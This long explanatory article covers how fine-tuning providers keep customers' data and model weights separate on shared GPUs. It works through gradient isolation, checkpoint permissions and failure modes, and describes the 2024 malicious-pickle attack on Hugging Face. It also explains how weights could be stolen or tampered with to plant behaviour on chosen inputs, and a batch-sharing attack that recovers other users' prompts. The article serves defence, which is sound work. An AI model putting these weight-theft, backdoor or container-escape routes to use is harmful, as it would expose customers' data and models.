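# Keeping Customers' Fine-Tuning Jobs and Model Weights Apart on Shared Training Infrastructure

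## What the customers of a fine-tuning service share

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model, called the base model, on new examples so that it handles a task, a style or a specialist vocabulary better. Many companies that want a fine-tuned model don't own the hardware to make one. They send their examples to a provider, such as Microsoft, Together AI or Fireworks AI, which runs the training on its own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. A provider runs many of these fine-tuning jobs at once, for customers who don't know each other and may be competitors. In cloud computing these customers are called tenants, and no tenant should be able to access another's data or models.

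A model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Together AI, which uses LoRA by default, says an adapter has 0.1% to 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning would train. Because adapters are small, they take little compute to train and are easy to steal. Several adapters can also share one copy of the base model, which gives providers a reason to run several customers' adapters in the same program.

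### One job from upload to deletion

A job begins when the customer uploads a file of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Microsoft stores the file in Azure Storage, in the same region as the customer's account, and keeps it "logically isolated" by the customer's subscription and credentials, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*. Logical isolation means that access rules separate customers' files. The files can sit in the same storage system, and one wrong rule can expose them.

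Some providers let the customer keep the dataset file. Fireworks' *Secure Training* describes two ways to do this. Fireworks can read the dataset in place from a storage bucket that the customer owns, or it can work without a stored dataset, in which case the customer runs the training loop in-house and sends batches of tokens, the numbers into which a model's software converts text. The provider still receives the content either way. Fireworks warns that "tokenization is not anonymization or encryption", since anyone with the matching tokenizer can turn the numbers back into text.

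The job then waits in a queue. OpenAI's *Jobs*, the technical reference for the company's fine-tuning service, lists the states a job can pass through: validating files, queued, running, and then succeeded, failed or cancelled. (OpenAI is leaving this business, and existing customers can start new training jobs only through January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted on its developer forum under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.) During the wait, the control plane, which is the software that accepts jobs, assigns them to machines and grants permissions, determines where the job will run. That can be far from where the customer uploaded the file. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a "Global" price tier that copies data and weights to whatever region does the training, so a second copy of the dataset can exist before training begins. It also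 describes a "Developer" tier that runs on idle capacity, has no guaranteed location, and may interrupt a job and resume it later.

The machine then needs the data and the base model nearby. China Merchants Bank, which trains and runs models on nearly 10,000 accelerator cards, describes the path its jobs take in *One Heterogeneous Compute Pool, Two Workload Types*, published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts much of the open-source software involved. One component checks the job against its quota and admits it, a second picks the servers, a third assigns the accelerators, and a caching layer brings the dataset and the checkpoints near the machines. The cache is another place where tenants' files are stored. Together AI makes a further copy when it converts the dataset to tokens and stores the result as an archive that the customer can download.

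In each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired answers, and slightly adjusts the trainable weights. GPU memory holds the base model, the batch, the gradients (used to work out which way to move each weight) and the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients). If the customer sends the batches, as at Fireworks, they also pass through the provider's queues and retry buffers, where results can remain after the operation finishes.

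The job also writes logs. Most entries are routine measurements of the loss, the share of tokens predicted correctly, and the throughput. Error messages are riskier because, as Fireworks notes, they can include information from the request that failed. OpenAI also lets a customer send metrics to Weights & Biases, an outside service for tracking experiments, where they are subject to that company's access rules.

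The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. OpenAI makes one after each epoch (a full pass through the dataset) and keeps the last three. Microsoft also gives customers the last three, which they can copy to other accounts through a programming interface. Anyone with access to these checkpoints could use them as working models. A checkpoint meant for resuming an interrupted job can also contain the optimizer state.

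What comes out at the end is an adapter, a full set of weights, or both. A LoRA job at Together AI yields the adapter and also merged weights, in which the adapter has been folded into the base model. The service can list both in its model registry, and one command downloads them. Microsoft keeps finished models in Azure Storage and encrypts them there, but only, as Microsoft specifies, while they are not deployed. Deployment loads the weights into GPU memory so that the model can answer requests, and ordinary GPUs need them there in readable form. (A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor closed to the machine's own operator, narrows who can look.)

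Deletion may leave more behind than a customer expects. Microsoft removes a deployment if nobody calls the model for 15 days, but the model itself stays in storage until the customer deletes it separately. Fireworks keeps checkpoints and customer-visible training logs for 30 days, but says this limit does not cover all operational records, performance profiles, exported models or backups.

### How long a theft takes

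For a base model with 8 billion weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 (the rank is the setting that governs an adapter's size) has about 42 million weights, half a percent of the model's total. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, the adapter takes up about 84 MB and the full model 16 GB. Adapter files are larger for larger base models and higher ranks, and Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) describes "a few hundred megabytes" as common.

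The full training state is even bigger. In a common setup, full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For a model with 8 billion weights, that comes to 128 GB. A saved checkpoint can be somewhat smaller because it can leave out the gradients.

A network connection of 1 Gbit/s moves 125 MB per second.

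| What someone copies | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 16 | 84 MB | 0.7 seconds |
| Full weights | 16 GB | about 2 minutes |
| Full training state | 128 GB | about 17 minutes |

One gigabit per second is slow for a data center, so these times are high estimates. An operator who watches for unusually large outgoing transfers has some chance of noticing a 17-minute transfer at full speed, but almost no chance of noticing the adapter, which is smaller than many training files (Microsoft accepts files of up to 512 MB). Capping the speed of outgoing traffic is a sensible defense for very large models but does little for an adapter, which is protected by controlling who can read the file.

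The thief also needs the base model to use a stolen adapter. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but an adapter for a model that only its maker holds is worth much less outside the maker's service.

### Why providers share

A provider could avoid most of the trouble by giving every customer separate machines. The main reason to share them is money. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) cites a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a recent GPU, and GPUs are idle much of the time. The paper reports measurements from 319 GPUs of a university cluster, sampled every 100 milliseconds for ten days in fall 2024. On average, the cluster used 29% of its GPU computing capacity and 16% of its GPU memory. Yet the median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours for its GPU, and the median multi-GPU job waited two days. The scheduler assigned whole GPUs, and half of the single-GPU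 jobs used less than 5% of the one they received.

Chemists and chemical engineers dominated that cluster, so its numbers don't apply directly to a fine-tuning company. But industrial clusters look only moderately better. According to a review cited by Zhang and Liao (2026) in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, typical utilization at Alibaba, SenseTime, Microsoft and others is between 25% and 50%. Zhang and Liao also analyzed 40 million records from Alibaba. In 52.7% of them, a job had been assigned to a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. Some of this waste can be reduced without sharing. In a replay of the Alibaba data, admitting jobs in a better order cut the share of GPUs held by such jobs from 43.6% to 27.2%.

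The other expense is loading repeated copies of the base model. Five customers who fine-tune the same model on separate setups load it five times, although only their small adapters differ. China Merchants Bank put five tenants on one copy and reports 80% less accelerator use for that setup. It has also tested eight tenants on one copy. Average utilization across the whole platform rose from 35% to over 60%, which CNCF attributes to several changes combined. The bank built the platform in-house, however, so its tenants presumably have less reason to distrust each other than customers of a public service do.

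### The levels at which tenants meet

A common training process, which the bank chose, is the closest form of sharing. Each tenant has a separate adapter, configuration and training state, but one program handles them all, and the operating system does not isolate tenants from one another inside it. The program itself has to track which gradients belong to which tenant's adapter.

One level out, tenants run separate programs on the same GPU. Red Hat, which sells software for running such clusters, distinguishes giving a workload the whole GPU, dividing the GPU into hardware partitions with their own memory and compute units, and time-slicing, in which programs take turns. It recommends whole GPUs for training and says that time-slicing cannot guarantee full isolation. *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure*, a tutorial by NVIDIA, the main maker of these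 chips, gives three teams a third of one GPU each, and each team sees only its own jobs. The scheduler assigns jobs to GPUs and sets their shares, but it does not enforce the memory limits in hardware, so the applications have to respect them.

Tenants who each have their own GPU may still share a server, including its processor, main memory, local disks and often its operating system. They may also share the fast links between GPUs. Red Hat points out that GPUs on such a link can exchange data freely by default. The operator therefore has to partition the links to match how the GPUs are divided among tenants.

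Customers may also share a network and storage. Many providers manage their machines with Kubernetes, an open-source system that places containers on servers. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* explains that, by default, all workloads in a cluster can communicate with each other and their traffic is unencrypted. An operator can write policies that forbid this communication, but the policies have no effect if the installed network plugin doesn't support them. Storage volumes can remain after the job that used them ends, and unless the operator sets them to be deleted on release, another customer's job might receive one.

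Each job or service acts under an account, called a service identity, that determines which files it can read in shared storage. If one identity can open every customer's files, a flaw in the service that uses it could expose them all. Fireworks reduces this risk for customers who keep their data in their own cloud. Its access token usually includes the customer's account number, and the customer's cloud rejects tokens issued for anyone else, though Fireworks notes that buckets on Google's cloud work without this check.

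A mistake in the control plane cancels protections at lower layers, because a tenant who can change another tenant's settings can switch off the network policies or grant a job permissions it should not have. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* therefore recommends a separate Kubernetes control plane for each tenant, but allows several to run on the same physical servers if they are isolated strongly enough from each other.

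### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated servers

Containers, virtual machines and dedicated servers are three common ways to isolate customers from one another. A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on its host machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor, a layer of software smaller than a kernel, separates it from other virtual machines on the same host. A dedicated server is used by only one customer.

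Most of this software assumes containers because they start quickly and add little overhead, but they are the weakest of the three forms of isolation. In a container escape, code in one container exploits a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets containers up, to take over the host machine. It can then read whatever the other containers there hold. Tenants that share a kernel also share a GPU driver, so updating it for one tenant updates it for all. Google Cloud, whose engineers created Kubernetes, writes that Kubernetes "cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants".

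An attacker inside a virtual machine has to get through the guest kernel and then the hypervisor to escape. NVIDIA expects virtual machines to suit most needs at a lower cost than dedicated servers, but still advises against placing two tenants' virtual machines on one server where the operator can avoid it. A provider can also give each tenant a virtual machine and run that tenant's jobs in containers inside it, so that an attacker who escapes a container reaches only their own jobs.

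Dedicated servers keep customers from sharing a machine at the same time, but they cost the most. A previous customer's data or firmware changes could still remain on a server, so before reassigning it the operator has to wipe its memory and local disks and return the firmware of every device to a known good state. NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements* allows a device to be reassigned only after someone has verified the wipe. Dedicated servers also help little if customers still share a control plane. An attacker who escapes from a container finds only one customer's files on the machine, but may be able to use the permissions of the Kubernetes agent running there to reach other servers, a route that the Kubernetes documentation describes.

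How much isolation a service needs depends on what its customers can run. Someone who can submit only a dataset and a few settings has to find a flaw in the provider's own code to attack other tenants. Someone who rents a machine, or uploads a model that carries code with it, is already running programs beside them. In NVIDIA's tutorial, teams within one company share servers, while tenants who don't trust each other get separate servers, networks and storage. The customers of a public fine-tuning service belong in the second group, however much money sharing would save.

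### Attackers and harms

The main attacker considered here is another customer who uses a valid account to reach someone else's job. Sharing infrastructure creates this danger. A company that trained on its own secured hardware would still have to worry about thieves and dishonest employees, but not about a stranger's job running alongside its own.

An outsider with stolen credentials can get in without exploiting any flaw in the isolation between customers. The control plane treats anyone who presents a customer's key as that customer, and an engineer's key may open many customers' files. The third attacker is the provider's own staff, against whom customers depend mostly on the provider's internal rules. Microsoft, for instance, lets authorized employees see prompts and outputs that its abuse monitoring has flagged, from special workstations and with a manager's approval for each request.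 Customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer controls and can revoke, reduce this dependence somewhat. The three kinds of attacker can overlap in practice, since a customer who escapes from a container may find the provider's credentials on the host and gain the same access as an insider.

Any of them can do three kinds of damage, and a defense against one may not protect against the others. One is reading the training examples, whether in the uploaded file, the tokenized copy, a retry buffer or an error log. Another is stealing weights by copying an adapter, a checkpoint or a full model. The thief gets the result of the training without paying for it, and perhaps some of the data too, since a model can reproduce passages it was trained on. Fireworks classes checkpoints and adapters as "sensitive learned artifacts" for this or a similar reason.

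Of the three harms, customers are least likely to notice altered weights. Altering them requires write access, while the other two harms require read access. The file keeps its name and size, and the model may behave normally except on inputs the attacker targets. Encrypting stored weights doesn't stop an attacker who uses an account authorized to write to storage. The change can also spread, because customers often start new jobs from earlier checkpoints, and merging a tampered adapter permanently changes the model's weights. A provider can catch a swapped file by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights when training ends and checking it before every load, but this doesn't detect tampering that happened during training.

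## Training many customers' adapters on one copy of a model

Some public services train several customers' adapters in one program, on one copy of the base model, as China Merchants Bank does in-house. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched one called Tinker in October 2025, and that by December customers could use it to train adapters for Kimi K2, a model with one trillion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of Kimi K2 takes up 2 terabytes of GPU memory, so few customers could afford their own.

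A Tinker customer runs the training loop and sends the service two kinds of request, one to compute gradients on a batch of examples and one to update the adapter. According to Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood*, the company assigns each job to a pool of machines that work in lockstep. In each round, called a clock cycle, the pool can process several adapters, "often from different users". If a customer sends both requests together, the pool handles them in the same cycle. Waiting for the first result before sending the second request takes three cycles.

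ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing platform, offers an open-source counterpart that accepts the same commands. ModelScope's *Twinkle* describes both the software and a hosted service, which trains on one base model at a time and has used Qwen3.8-27B since August 2026. Each customer has their own adapter weights, optimizer and loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors). ModelScope's *Multi-Tenancy Training* (2026) advertises this as "Complete Isolation", a description of the design rather than a test result.

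### What one copy saves

Sharing one copy of the base model mainly saves memory. In *MuxTune*, Xue, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured a LoRA job on a model with 7 billion weights and found that the base model filled 13.4 of the 18.1 GB in use. Their system, also called MuxTune, loads the base model once for all the jobs. It combines small jobs into one batch to keep the GPU busy, and alternates between larger groups of jobs so that one group computes while another waits for data from a different GPU.

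Xue and colleagues tested MuxTune on models with 2.7 to 30 billion weights, using 2 to 16 NVIDIA A40 GPUs. It processed up to 2.33 times as many tokens per second as Hugging Face's fine-tuning library and up to 1.87 times as many as NVIDIA's NeMo, both of which gave every job its own copy of the model. On newer H100 GPUs, the lead over NeMo grew to more than fivefold. In a memory test on two A40s, separate copies ran out of memory after 15 jobs, when MuxTune needed 4.67 times less. The paper's headline figure of 5.29 is for 32 jobs, more than separate copies could fit. These are best cases. In a simulation that replayed a week of job arrivals on a 128-GPU cluster, MuxTune was 1.61 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, which is probably closer to what a provider would see.

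Sharing can also waste GPU time if the provider does it carelessly. In *LobRA*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained six adapters together for a 7-billion-weight model on 16 A100 GPUs, and twelve each for models with 32 and 70 billion weights on 64 A800s. The obvious approach, which pools everyone's examples and spreads them over identical copies of the base model, took more GPU time than running the jobs one after another. Long texts need more memory, so every copy had to span as many GPUs as the longest text required, which slowed the short texts with unnecessary communication between GPUs. LobRA sets up copies of different sizes and sends most short texts to the small ones, which cut GPU time by 45% to 61% compared with the obvious approach. LobRA was also 1.32 to 1.44 times as fast as separate jobs that used the same techniques, a saving of roughly a quarter to a third, and this is the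 relevant comparison for deciding whether to share at all.

Reinforcement learning needs a different arrangement. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MARLaaS*, estimate that writing and scoring take 10 to 100 times as long as the weight update that follows. Their system therefore batches the writing across customers but updates one customer's adapter at a time. With a 14-billion-weight model, ten copies of a Wikipedia-search task took 3.7 hours, compared with 24.5 hours when the system ran them in sequence on separate GPUs for writing and training. Updating adapters one at a time is also safer, since no two customers' gradients are in the same calculation. However, adapters must wait their turn to be updated, and the researchers expect this queue to become a bottleneck as the number of customers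 grows.

### Why the gradients stay apart

Inside the model, each layer turns a list of numbers x into another list y. In what follows a row is one customer's example in the shared batch. For row i, which belongs to customer t, a layer with a LoRA adapter computes

yᵢ = W xᵢ + (α/r) · Bₜ Aₜ xᵢ

W is the layer's frozen matrix, which all customers share. Aₜ reduces xᵢ to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and Bₜ expands them to the size of the output. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter affects the output, and α/r is the default scaling in LoRA software such as MindNLP. Only Aₜ and Bₜ change during training.

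Suppose two customers have one row each and every matrix is a single number, with W = 2 and α/r = 1. Each customer's loss is half the squared error.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 3 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output, Wx + BAx | 7.5 | 1 |
| Desired output | 9 | 0 |
| Error g, output minus desired | −1.5 | 1 |
| Gradient for B, which is g·A·x | −4.5 | 2 |
| Gradient for A, which is g·B·x | −2.25 | −0.5 |

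The program minimizes the sum of the two losses, L = L₁ + L₂. Customer 1's loss is L₁ = ½(2·3 + B₁·A₁·3 − 9)². It does not contain A₂ or B₂, so its derivative with respect to either is exactly zero. If customer 1 replaces the desired output 9 with 100, customer 1's gradients change to −277.5 and −138.75, while customer 2's are still 2 and −0.5.

With full-size matrices the gradients for customer 1 are

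∂L/∂B₁ = (α/r) · g₁ (A₁x₁)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A₁ = (α/r) · B₁ᵀ g₁ x₁ᵀ

where g₁ is the derivative of L₁ with respect to y₁, and the raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Everything on the right-hand side belongs to customer 1.

This works only if W is frozen. Full fine-tuning would also need a gradient for W, g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ, which is −4.5 + 1 = −3.5 in the example. That sum combines both customers' data, so updating W with it would let each customer's data affect everyone's model. Services of this kind therefore offer adapters, and Twinkle gives a customer who wants full fine-tuning temporary exclusive use of the model.

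A real model has dozens of layers, so the argument has to hold for all of them together. In the backward pass through a layer, customer 1's error becomes (W + (α/r)·B₁A₁)ᵀg₁, which again involves nothing of customer 2's. Xue and colleagues likewise point out that stacking two customers' batches, multiplying the stack by W and splitting the result gives the same output as multiplying each batch separately, and that the same is true of the backward pass. They report that training converged consistently, with a mean-square deviation of 0.07.

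Because GPUs round when they add, the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the result. That order may change with the shape of the batch, so one customer's result can depend slightly on who else is in the batch. This doesn't harm the model's quality, but a customer who needs exactly repeatable runs may not get them.

### Where the separation can fail

The formula works only if a table in the program correctly records which customer owns each row. If an entry is wrong, customer 1's example passes through customer 2's adapter. Customer 1 then receives output shaped by customer 2's training, and customer 2's adapter learns from customer 1's data. SkyRL, an open-source training system that offers Tinker's interface, provides an example of how programmers address this. In May 2026 the developer erictang000 (2026) posted a code change under which every training request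 includes its model's name, and the program loads the matching adapter before doing anything else. A companion change by erictang000 checks that every model named in a mixed batch of prompts exists on the server, but it would not catch a valid name attached to the wrong row.

Switching between customers also requires switching the other data that SkyRL stores for each adapter: a more precise copy of the weights, the Adam optimizer's two running averages, and any gradients waiting for the next update. If a bug left customer 1's running averages in place, customer 2's next update would move partly in the direction of customer 1's past gradients. According to ModelScope's *MultiLoraMegatronModel*, one version of Twinkle creates its adapter slots before training starts, by default five with ranks up to 32, and a customer with a smaller rank uses only part of a slot. The provider has to make sure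 that nothing from the previous customer remains in the slot.

Attention lets each token in a text draw on earlier ones, and it is the main step designed to combine information across positions. When a program packs several short texts into one long sequence to avoid padding, attention can mix them unless it is restricted. Lin and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, a block-diagonal mask, which permits attention within each text and forbids it between texts. Without the mask, customer 2's tokens could draw on customer 1's if customer 1's text came first. Less obviously, customer 2's loss would then depend on numbers that customer 1's adapter had produced, so its gradient with respect to that adapter, which was zero in the example, would no longer be zero. MuxTune avoids most of this risk by packing each customer's texts separately. A faulty mask can then mix only texts from the same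 customer, which hurts quality but not confidentiality.

Gradient clipping breaks the separation between customers, even in code without bugs, if the program clips their adapters together. To avoid large jumps, training programs often cap the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrink every entry in proportion when the length exceeds the cap. With a cap of 1 in the example, customer 2's gradient for B falls from 2 to 0.97 if the program clips each adapter separately, and to 0.37 if it clips both together. If customer 1 then asks for an output of 100, clipping them together reduces customer 2's gradient to 0.006, and customer 2's adapter hardly moves in that step. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels a constant reduction but not one that varies from step to step. Clipping each adapter separately fixes the problem.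 A program that averages the loss over all rows in the batch has a related fault, since extra rows from other customers shrink everyone's gradient. MuxTune computes each customer's loss independently.

Mixture-of-experts models add another shared resource. In these models, a router sends each token to a few specialized blocks, called experts, and some implementations limit how many tokens an expert accepts per batch. Tokens beyond the limit skip the expert. If the limit applies to the whole batch, one customer's tokens can displace another's and change the result. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), Yona, Shumailov, Hayes and Carlini exploited this kind of dependence by placing their own queries in the same batch as a victim's. They recovered the victim's prompt from a two-layer version of Mixtral in which each expert picked its own tokens up to a fixed number. Their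 target was a model that answered prompts, but a shared training batch with the same routing would have the same weakness. ModelScope's training service ran on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for about a week in April 2026, though that alone doesn't show whether it limited its experts across customers. A provider can remove the problem by dropping no tokens or by counting each customer's tokens separately.

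Invalid numbers can spread between jobs too. An excessive learning rate can push an adapter's values beyond what the number format can hold, after which calculations return NaN, short for "not a number". Xue and colleagues state that MuxTune's design keeps such a failure within the job that caused it, and the algebra supports this claim as long as the program applies only the right adapter to each row. A program might instead run every adapter on every row and multiply the unwanted results by zero, which works for ordinary numbers but fails here because zero times NaN is NaN. Joint clipping is worse because one NaN makes the overall gradient length NaN, and scaling by that length makes every customer's gradient NaN. Tinker's customers set their own optimizer parameters, so a provider like Tinker should expect absurd values, whether accidental or deliberate.

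Wrong row tables, faulty masks, joint clipping and spreading NaNs follow from the arithmetic, and anyone can reproduce them in a few lines of code. Developers have also measured, in working systems, how the timing of one customer's job depends on the others. Thinking Machines tells customers that a small batch takes as long per step as a large one, and that waiting times depend on the load. Yu and colleagues trained three different tasks in lockstep. The grade-school math task finished generating its answers in 23 seconds and then waited another 60, mainly for tasks with longer answers. A customer who times each step can therefore learn roughly how busy the others are. Learning what they are training on would take much more, and the timing and memory effects of the GPU itself are a separate subject. MARLaaS reduces the waiting by letting each task proceed at its own pace, though customers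 still compete for memory and for their turn to update.

### Checkpoint names and access checks

Once training ends or pauses, a service keeps customers apart mostly by giving each checkpoint a name and a rule about who may use it. Tinker gives each checkpoint an address that starts with `tinker://`, followed by the run's identifier, the type of checkpoint and a name such as "step-100". ModelScope's addresses work the same way but start with `twinkle://`. Customers paste these addresses into scripts and configuration files, so a service has to assume that strangers will see some of them. An address must therefore identify a file without giving the caller any right to it.

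Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* describes Tinker's access rules. Every checkpoint belongs to a project, and every project to an organization, normally one customer company. To start a new run in one project from a checkpoint in another, a user needs permission to train in the first project and to read the checkpoint in the second. Only the person who opened a session can run training steps in it, even if colleagues may read the results. Trying to open a session in someone else's project gives the same "not found" error as trying to open one in a project that doesn't exist, so outsiders can't use the errors to find out which projects are real.

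The default settings are looser within an organization. Sessions go into a Default project unless the customer specifies another, and everyone in the organization can read and write there. A consultancy that trains models for several clients under one Tinker account would have to create a project for each client to keep their work separate.

Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes a command that publishes a checkpoint, after which other Tinker users can load it from its address. The permissions page, which rules out sharing a single checkpoint or making a project public, doesn't mention this exception. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint*, only the owner of the training run can publish its checkpoints. An engineer who owns a training run could therefore expose a company's adapter to all of Tinker's customers with one command, and an administrator who had read only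 the permissions page would have no reason to look for it.

A sample listing in the same documentation includes a 102 MB adapter and a 306 MB training checkpoint. The checkpoint is three times as large, as expected if it holds Adam's two running averages as well as the weights. Tinker lets people whose role is limited to using finished models work with the adapter but not the training checkpoint. This keeps the optimizer's history from people who don't need it.

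### Parameter servers and their successors

While a job is running, some component has to hold the current weights and send them to the machines that need them. The classic choice is a parameter server, which stores weights under keys. A worker pulls the weights for the keys it needs, computes gradients on its share of the data and pushes the gradients to the server under the same keys. The server combines the gradients from all workers and updates the weights.

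*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Mu Li and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known version of the parameter server. It makes one server machine responsible for each key and lets groups of workers keep their parameters in separate namespaces. Neither feature establishes ownership in the sense that customers of a shared service need. Assigning a key to a server determines where the weights are stored but doesn't restrict who may read them. Namespaces prevent groups from accidentally overwriting each other's weights, but they stop an intruder only if the server verifies that the caller is entitled to use the namespace. They were enough for the paper's setting, in which one operator controlled the machines.

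A parameter server that customers share has to check every pull and every push. It should take the customer's identity from the caller's credentials and never from a field in the request, since anyone can enter another customer's identifier there. Reading and writing need separate permissions. Someone who can only push can't copy an adapter, but can ruin it or train it to misbehave on chosen inputs. Each push should include the version of the weights it was based on, so that the server can reject an old gradient that someone resends. No worker should be able to open every customer's keys, because a bug in that worker could then bypass all of these checks.

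Tinker's customers send examples rather than gradients, and the provider's machines compute and apply the gradients. The parameter server's role has moved inside the training system, where it is easy to overlook because no one calls it by that name. In MARLaaS, a manager program fills this role and stores each task's adapter, optimizer state, answers awaiting training and version number. The training engine takes the next set of answers from a queue, updates the corresponding adapter and returns the new version to the manager. The system starts writing new answers for that task only after this. The version number keeps training accurate, but it would also expose a stale update. SkyRL's equivalent is the store of adapters described above, keyed by model identifier.

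These stores rely on the program around them to send the right key, so the service has to check the customer earlier, where the request comes in. SkyRL tests whether a model is known by checking only that its key exists. A public service would also have to check that the key belongs to the customer who sent the request, as Tinker's rule about session creators does, and make sure nothing along the way can swap it for another.

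### Adapters that share a basis

The adapters discussed so far are separate by design, but some memory-saving methods deliberately give up that separation. A provider that serves hundreds of adapters can't keep them all on the GPU, and moving them in and out takes time. Adapters for the same base model tend to have something in common, so the provider can store the common part once and keep only a small remainder for each customer.

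*Compress then Serve* (2025), by Gabrielsson and colleagues, does this to finished adapters. It approximates each customer's BₜAₜ by a product U Sₜ V, where U and V are the basis shared by all customers and the small matrix Sₜ is specific to one customer. The method computes the basis from all the adapters at once, sometimes hundreds, so every customer's private training data influences the basis that everyone else's model uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, object that this "may raise data isolation concerns", and that the provider has to recompute the basis whenever a customer joins or leaves. Until the provider does so, a departed customer's data still influences the basis.

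How much could leak depends on the number of customers and on who can see the basis. Suppose there are only two adapters, both of rank 1, with B matrices that are single columns b₁ and b₂, and the basis has room for both. Customer 1 knows b₁, so if they can download U, they can remove the b₁ direction from the space it covers and find the direction of the remaining part of b₂. When hundreds of adapters are compressed into a few dozen directions, the basis contains only blends of them, and this subtraction no longer works. A service can prevent direct inspection by keeping U and V on its own machines, though customers can still observe the basis indirectly through their models' answers. This leak is a weakness in principle, and much less serious than a stolen adapter.

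Share, a method by Kaushik and colleagues (2026), updates the common part each time a new customer's data arrives. Li and colleagues point out that this changes all existing customers' models without their knowledge. For a company that has tested and approved a model, such a change may matter more than the leak. A malicious customer could also upload data chosen to push the common part in a harmful direction.

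Li and colleagues' own proposal, SALT, builds the common part from public data only. The provider first trains what they call a centroid for each field, such as mathematics or coding, on public datasets. It then freezes the centroid, and each customer trains a small remainder on private data. Customer t's layer becomes

yᵢ = W xᵢ + C xᵢ + Dₜ xᵢ

where C is the centroid and Dₜ is the customer's remainder, with a rank of 1 or 2. Since C is as frozen as W, the earlier argument applies unchanged, and customer 1's loss again has zero gradient for D₂. New customers don't alter C, and a customer who leaves takes away everything the private data produced.

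The restriction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least in fields that the public data covers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, SALT with a remainder of rank 1 solved 56.9%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary adapter of rank 16 and 49.0% for Compress then Serve at its most accurate setting. This comparison is biased toward SALT because the mathematics centroid had been trained on GSM8K's training problems. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions that the centroid was not trained on, SALT scored 34.3% and the ordinary adapter 34.8%. If a customer's data resembles none of the provider's fields, SALT uses an ordinary adapter, so the businesses with the most unusual data, who may also have the most to protect, would gain nothing from it.

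Li and colleagues write that SALT guarantees strict data isolation. That is true of the training calculation if the provider implements it correctly, but the remainder still needs the same protection in storage as any other adapter. The remainder was 0.85 MB in the GSM8K test, compared with 13.6 MB for the ordinary rank-16 adapter, so it is even quicker to copy.

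## Uploaded models that reached other models: Hugging Face, Replicate and Vertex AI

Tinker's customers send only examples and settings, so the provider runs only its own code. Other services let customers upload finished models or whole training programs. In 2024 security researchers demonstrated attacks using such uploads on Hugging Face, Replicate and Google's Vertex AI. In each case the service ran code contained in the upload, and that code could act under an identity with access to far more than the uploader's own files. All three companies have since fixed the reported flaws. Two of the three attacks targeted services that run finished models, but a fine-tuning provider takes on the same risk if it deploys a customer's model or runs a customer's training script.

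### Why opening a model file can run code

Many programs save models with pickle, a Python tool that writes objects to a file and rebuilds them later. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Most are harmless, such as creating a list or inserting a number. But some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function, so the format also has an instruction that calls a function by name with inputs from the file. By default, pickle accepts almost any function, so whoever writes the file can pick one that starts a program or opens a network connection.

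*Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the code runs as soon as a program loads the file, before the program can check that it has received a model. The file can also contain a complete set of working weights, in which case the user gets the expected model and has no reason to be suspicious.

Pickle is the least visible way to upload code. Some services also accept containers, build instructions or training scripts, which are all programs by design.

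### Hugging Face: from one model to the shared cluster

Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models, some of which customers keep private. Its Inference API let people try a model on the company's hardware. In April 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, described how its researchers had copied the language model GPT-2, altered its pickle file and uploaded the result as a private model. When they asked the model for a prediction, Hugging Face's server loaded the file and ran their code. They then made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when the prompt contained a keyword. Hugging Face scanned pickle files for malicious content and labeled the suspicious ones, but it still ran the labeled models.

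So far the researchers controlled only their own container, on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. They got further through the metadata service, an internal address where software on a cloud machine can look up the machine's settings and obtain temporary credentials for it. Nothing prevented a customer's container from using this address, so the researchers' code could obtain the identity of the machine it ran on. According to Wiz, this weakness is common in clusters on Amazon's Kubernetes service, where insecure default settings can cause it.

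They exchanged that identity for a Kubernetes token with the rights of a node, the Kubernetes term for a machine in the cluster. This required the cluster's name, which they couldn't guess, but the machine's default permissions let them look up the machines' descriptions, where a label contained it. With the token they could list the workloads running in the cluster and read secrets (stored passwords and keys) associated with their own. Wiz calls this a container escape, though the researchers didn't have to break through the kernel, because the metadata service gave the machine's identity to any program that requested it.

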